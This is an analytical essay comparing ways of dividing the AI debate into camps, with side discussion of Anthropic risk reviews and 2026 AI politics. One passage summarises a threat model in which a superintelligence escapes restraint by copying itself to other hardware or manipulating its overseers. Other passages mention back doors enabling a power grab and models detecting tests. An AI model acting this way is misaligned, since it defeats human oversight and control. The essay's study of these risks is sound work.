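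Recent reviews of Anthropic's safety work suggest this could be difficult. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with the company that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI that automates AI research. METR again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed their early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. In its assessment of research at Anthropic, published the same day, METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

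Anthropic is less sure than Brooks that change will be gradual. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get bigger. It also acknowledges that models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

Brooks was partly right, since people were looking for danger well before any catastrophe and had set thresholds to warn them. But he imagined annoying and belligerent machines, which would be hard to miss. The warning signs of 2026 were ambiguous even to specialists with access to confidential data. Schneier and Sanders' promise that there will be time to change course looks too confident.

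### Have Schneier and Sanders changed their minds?

Schneier and Sanders don't seem to have changed their view of extinction risk since the 2023 essay. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, their 2025 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, begins with a long list of harms that includes deepfakes, deadlier warfare, exploited data workers and the industry's energy use. Most of the list would fit in the 2023 essay's section on reformers, and extinction and loss of control don't appear.

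Schneier and Sanders now put more emphasis on AI's benefits. They write that people often ask them to speak for the optimists, though they spend most of their time arguing for reform. They cite a survey of 232 scientists in which concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by almost three to one. They worry that scientists who see AI as a lost cause will leave its development to others. They want scientists to reform the industry, resist harmful uses, use AI responsibly and prepare institutions for its effects. To encourage them, they point to AI that predicts protein structures, translates neglected languages and helps policymakers take in the views of many constituents.

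Schneier's guarded endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came a few months earlier and fits what he wrote in June 2023 about signing the extinction statement. He had recently given a talk arguing that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of government, and had listed AI beside synthetic biology and nuclear weapons as a technology that could be catastrophic. On his own, Schneier has taken catastrophe more seriously than he did in the essay with Sanders, which treats it mostly as a distraction.

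## How else has the AI debate been divided, and which division fits best?

Schneier and Sanders sort people by their words and interests, though Schneier himself is hard to place in their scheme. People with similar interests may also fear different things, expect different futures or want different laws, and other writers have divided the debate in each of these ways.

### From two factions to a triangle

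In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the journalist Kelsey Piper described two factions in an article for Vox. A Royal Australian Air Force summary calls them bias and alignment. People who work on alignment try to make sure that much more capable systems will do what humans want. Piper thought the hostility between the two factions was unnecessary. She pointed out that climate researchers who model the worst cases don't usually accuse people working on today's heat waves of wasting their time.

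Piper's factions roughly match the essay's reformers and doomsayers, but she sorted people by their worries rather than by what they might gain. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson further divided the alignment side into Orthodox and Reform branches. He says the Orthodox tend to believe that a few elite engineers will save or doom humanity within a decade or two, and that climate change and the future of American democracy hardly matter by comparison. Schneier and Sanders' doomsayers look a lot like the Orthodox, but Aaronson thought a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies already belonged to Reform.

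Journalists looked at financial interests before Schneier and Sanders did. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) divided the technology industry into factions within days of the letter calling for a pause. In April 2023 a Washington Post guide, republished as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, offered to decode the factions' ideologies "(and financial incentives)", but cautioned that the groups were fairly fluid.

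The essay does not treat accelerationists, who think the main danger is slowing AI down, as a separate faction, and it groups some of them with the warriors. Häggström puts them at one corner of a triangle, with AI ethics and AI safety at the other two. His examples are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They fear that too much regulation and concern about safety will delay or prevent the benefits of AI, so they want companies to be free to develop it quickly.

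Häggström then asks which two corners belong together against the third, and finds that people have proposed every pairing. At a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who belongs to the ethics camp, argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark about whether AI posed an existential risk. Häggström himself would unite ethics and safety against accelerationism, since both want caution. The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar appeal in December 2022, on the grounds that AI companies didn't know how to control their systems, which was a problem for people worried about racist chatbots as well as those worried about killer robots.

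Émile Torres, a critic of AI safety, groups it with accelerationism. Torres and Gebru trace both camps to a set of futurist movements they call TESCREAL, which includes effective altruism and longtermism. Torres expects safety researchers to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström used to find this grouping absurd and still disagrees with it, but he concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and kept racing anyway.

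These pairings answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. LeCun and Mitchell agreed that existential risk wasn't real, while Torres is interested in where ideas came from. A lawmaker mostly needs to know who wants to restrain AI companies, and Häggström's pairing works best for that. Andreessen seems to make the same pairing, since his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress, according to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*.

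Garrison Lovely also describes three sides in the summary of his 2024 Jacobin article: people worried about extinction, people focused on AI ethics, and AI boosters. But he thinks the deeper divide is between making AI more profitable and making it more human. The podcast *The Last Invention* (2025) divides the debate into doomers, accelerationists and scouts, who want society to prepare for advanced AI.

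The Berkman Klein Center uses the name "AI Triad" for accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. It brought the schools together in a discussion whose speakers included Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. But "skeptic" is a poor substitute for "reformer", because a person can be sure that AI works and still object to who owns it.

### Sorting by forecast

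*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts by three predictions, which it calls dominance, extinction and replacement.

According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence, an AI that surpasses the best human minds at everything, will be able to overpower everyone else. Once AI can do AI research, progress no longer depends on human researchers, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and defences that end mutually assured destruction. It could disarm its rivals with few losses of its own, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes. This assumes the winner can control its own AI. Even then, a democracy might not survive its victory, because a small group controlling the system,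 or an engineer who had put in a back door, could seize power.

People who hold the extinction doctrine mostly agree about the speed of progress but not about control. They expect someone to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it pursue its operators' goals. It could then get around every attempt to restrain it, perhaps by copying itself onto other hardware or manipulating the people in charge. Humans might also hand over control gradually, as competition pushes companies and armies to delegate more decisions to AI. Most goals require energy and computing power, so the system would eventually take resources that humans need to live. The doctrine also covers futures in which people survive but never regain control.

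The replacement doctrine is much broader. Its supporters expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, but they expect countries, markets and the distinction between labour and capital to remain. Some predict new jobs and higher productivity, while others predict almost complete unemployment and worry that governments that no longer need workers would have little reason to educate them or respect their rights. The doctrine also includes harms that concern reformers, such as deepfakes and automated decisions that nobody is accountable for.

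Two of the four co-authors work at ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. The other two work at Conjecture, a London AI company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, has warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Both organisations' views are therefore close to the extinction doctrine. Amadori and colleagues describe the other two doctrines fairly, but their sympathies may show in places. They write that "virtually all experts" who think superintelligence is feasible soon expect it to be uncontrollable unless someone solves alignment first, but they cite no survey. They also list six estimates of the risk of extinction, of which only LeCun's is zero.

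Their scheme improves on the essay's by separating two fears that Schneier and Sanders treat very differently but rest on similar forecasts. A general who thinks China will use superintelligence to dominate the world and a researcher who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone disagree mainly about whether its builders can control it, which people can investigate.

But Amadori and colleagues admit that many people don't stay in one doctrine. They cite Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, under all three: his writing on export controls under dominance, his estimate of a 10–25% risk of catastrophe under extinction, and his essay on AI's benefits as an example of replacement.

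A person's forecast also doesn't show whether they welcome the future they predict. The AI pioneer Richard Sutton said that AI "could displace us from existence", and Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* quotes him as adding that "we should not resist succession". His forecast is similar to Bengio's, but their policy views are nearly opposite.

### Forecasts and bottlenecks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, divide the debate by two questions instead of one: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations.

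People who take only AI's potential seriously are technological determinists. They include many AI executives, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They also include some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology because they see little else that could keep society safe. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this approach can give society useful time but can also block progress, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

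Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, a determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a defender of the status quo replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask how to make them faster. They want institutions to reform. Making the models themselves safe is only one part of their plan, and they regard resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, as the most neglected defence.

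The chart appeared in the announcement of STABL, the non-profit the three were founding. They put themselves in the best corner, but that is no reason to reject the chart. It explains why an AI executive and a campaigner for a pause often sound so alike, which Schneier and Sanders' essay can't. It also corrects an easy misreading of *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, as a claim that AI will change little. Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal.

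Still, their two questions are about how change happens, not who gains from it. A chief executive and a trade unionist could both take AI and its bottlenecks seriously but want opposite things.

### Do the camps exist?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to sorting people into camps at all. In their September 2024 revision, they describe "Ethics" and "Alignment" as stereotypes and list many questions that don't divide people along those lines, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly available models are dangerous, how far anyone can steer technology, and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. Someone's answer to one of these questions doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others. Many groups also belong to neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers and most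 of the world outside the rich countries.

Bristow and colleagues also think the labels do harm. Political scientists have found that conflicts are more likely to turn destructive when people sort themselves into groups that agree on everything. When views are mixed, each side has what they call "surprising validators", people who sometimes agree with their opponents and can explain those opponents to their own side. Schneier was one when he signed the extinction statement, even if partly by accident. But the evidence on sorting comes from other conflicts, and Bristow and colleagues don't measure whether labels have made the AI debate worse.

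They think the stereotypes contain some truth, because people in the two groups do disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, and about whether to help the greatest number of people, including future generations, or put disadvantaged people first.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a survey to look for camps among AI experts. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. He found two clusters of beliefs. Some people see AI as a controllable tool, so they tend to think that humans can always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own.

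The answers overlap more than the names of the clusters suggest. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, a sensible position that belongs to neither cluster. Field connected beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, a fairly weak correlation.

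Field suspects that sceptics often don't know the arguments. Only 21% of his respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, and worried people may read more about the risks. Giving respondents a short text about AI hardly changed their views. The survey can't show how common each view is, because its response rate was 10% and it included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that also funded the work. It also couldn't have identified the reformers, because none of its nine statements concerned bias or labour.

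Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified them by keywords. Nearly 45% used only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and under 10% a mixture. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by a chain of at most five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

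The gap is real, then, but they exaggerate how fragile the connections across it are. They report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few people writing many papers, as in any field. Papers usually stick to one vocabulary, but 51% of the repeat authors had used both. That makes it harder to recognise a faction by its words, as Schneier and Sanders want readers to do.

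### Four people in three schemes

The schemes group the same people differently. Schneier and Sanders, Häggström, and Amadori and colleagues all classify Bengio explicitly, and the last two also classify Andreessen. The other entries are the nearest fit to what each person has written.

| | The 2023 essay (words and interests) | Häggström (worries) | Amadori and colleagues (forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
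| **Yoshua Bengio** | Doomsayer | Safety | Extinction |
| **Marc Andreessen** | Warrior, for want of anything closer | Accelerationism | Replacement |
| **Arvind Narayanan** | Reformer | Closest to ethics | Replacement |
| **Bruce Schneier** | Reformer who signed a doomsayers' statement | Between ethics and safety | Replacement, with some fear of catastrophe |

Bengio is easy to place in any of these divisions, but the others are harder. Sorting people by their forecasts puts Andreessen, Narayanan and Schneier together, although Andreessen has called slowing AI down a form of murder and Schneier wants to nationalize two of the leading companies. The essay separates them, but only by calling Andreessen a warrior, though his main quarrel is with domestic regulators.

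Häggström's triangle fits these four best, because it comes closest to sorting people by the policy they want. But it fits Narayanan badly, since he neither wants to race ahead nor thinks slowing AI is the main way to stay safe. It also has no corner for national security. A lawmaker who wants to predict how someone will vote or lobby would do well to start with the triangle, then ask what the person expects AI to be able to do.

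### The alliances of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as readers of the essay would expect. So did former national security adviser Susan Rice, former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen, and President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

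If signing makes someone a doomsayer, Bannon is one. He supports the same policy as Bengio, but he has little in common with the longtermists and cryptocurrency investors in the essay's portrait of doomsayers. He attacks AI companies as a populist, on behalf of workers and against technology billionaires, and in 2025 he fought attempts in Washington to stop states from regulating AI. He isn't one of the essay's reformers or warriors either.

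Bannon is part of a growing coalition that the journalist Jasmine Sun described in a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. It includes labour unions, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists opposed to data centres, and defenders of states' rights. The "AI populists" Sun has met see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power. This coalition hardly fits into Schneier and Sanders' three factions, but their claim that people who fear AI really fear corporations describes it rather well. They also expected left and right to find common ground on restraining the companies.

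The left has been slower to join the debate than that might suggest. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argued that the left had largely refused to take AI seriously and ceded the debate to the right. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership of AI companies, which drew wide attention a few months later, is a large exception.

The agreement between the White House and the AI companies fits the essay better. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Schneier and Sanders told readers to watch the warriors for this kind of joint rule-making by a government and large companies.

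But the accord's content comes from doomsayers, who ask for safety teams, and from reformers such as O'Neil, who were auditing algorithms long before 2026. A lawmaker who followed the essay would be suspicious of the companies' motives, which is reasonable because a voluntary promise can help a company avoid a law. Whether that suspicion is justified here depends largely on the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027.
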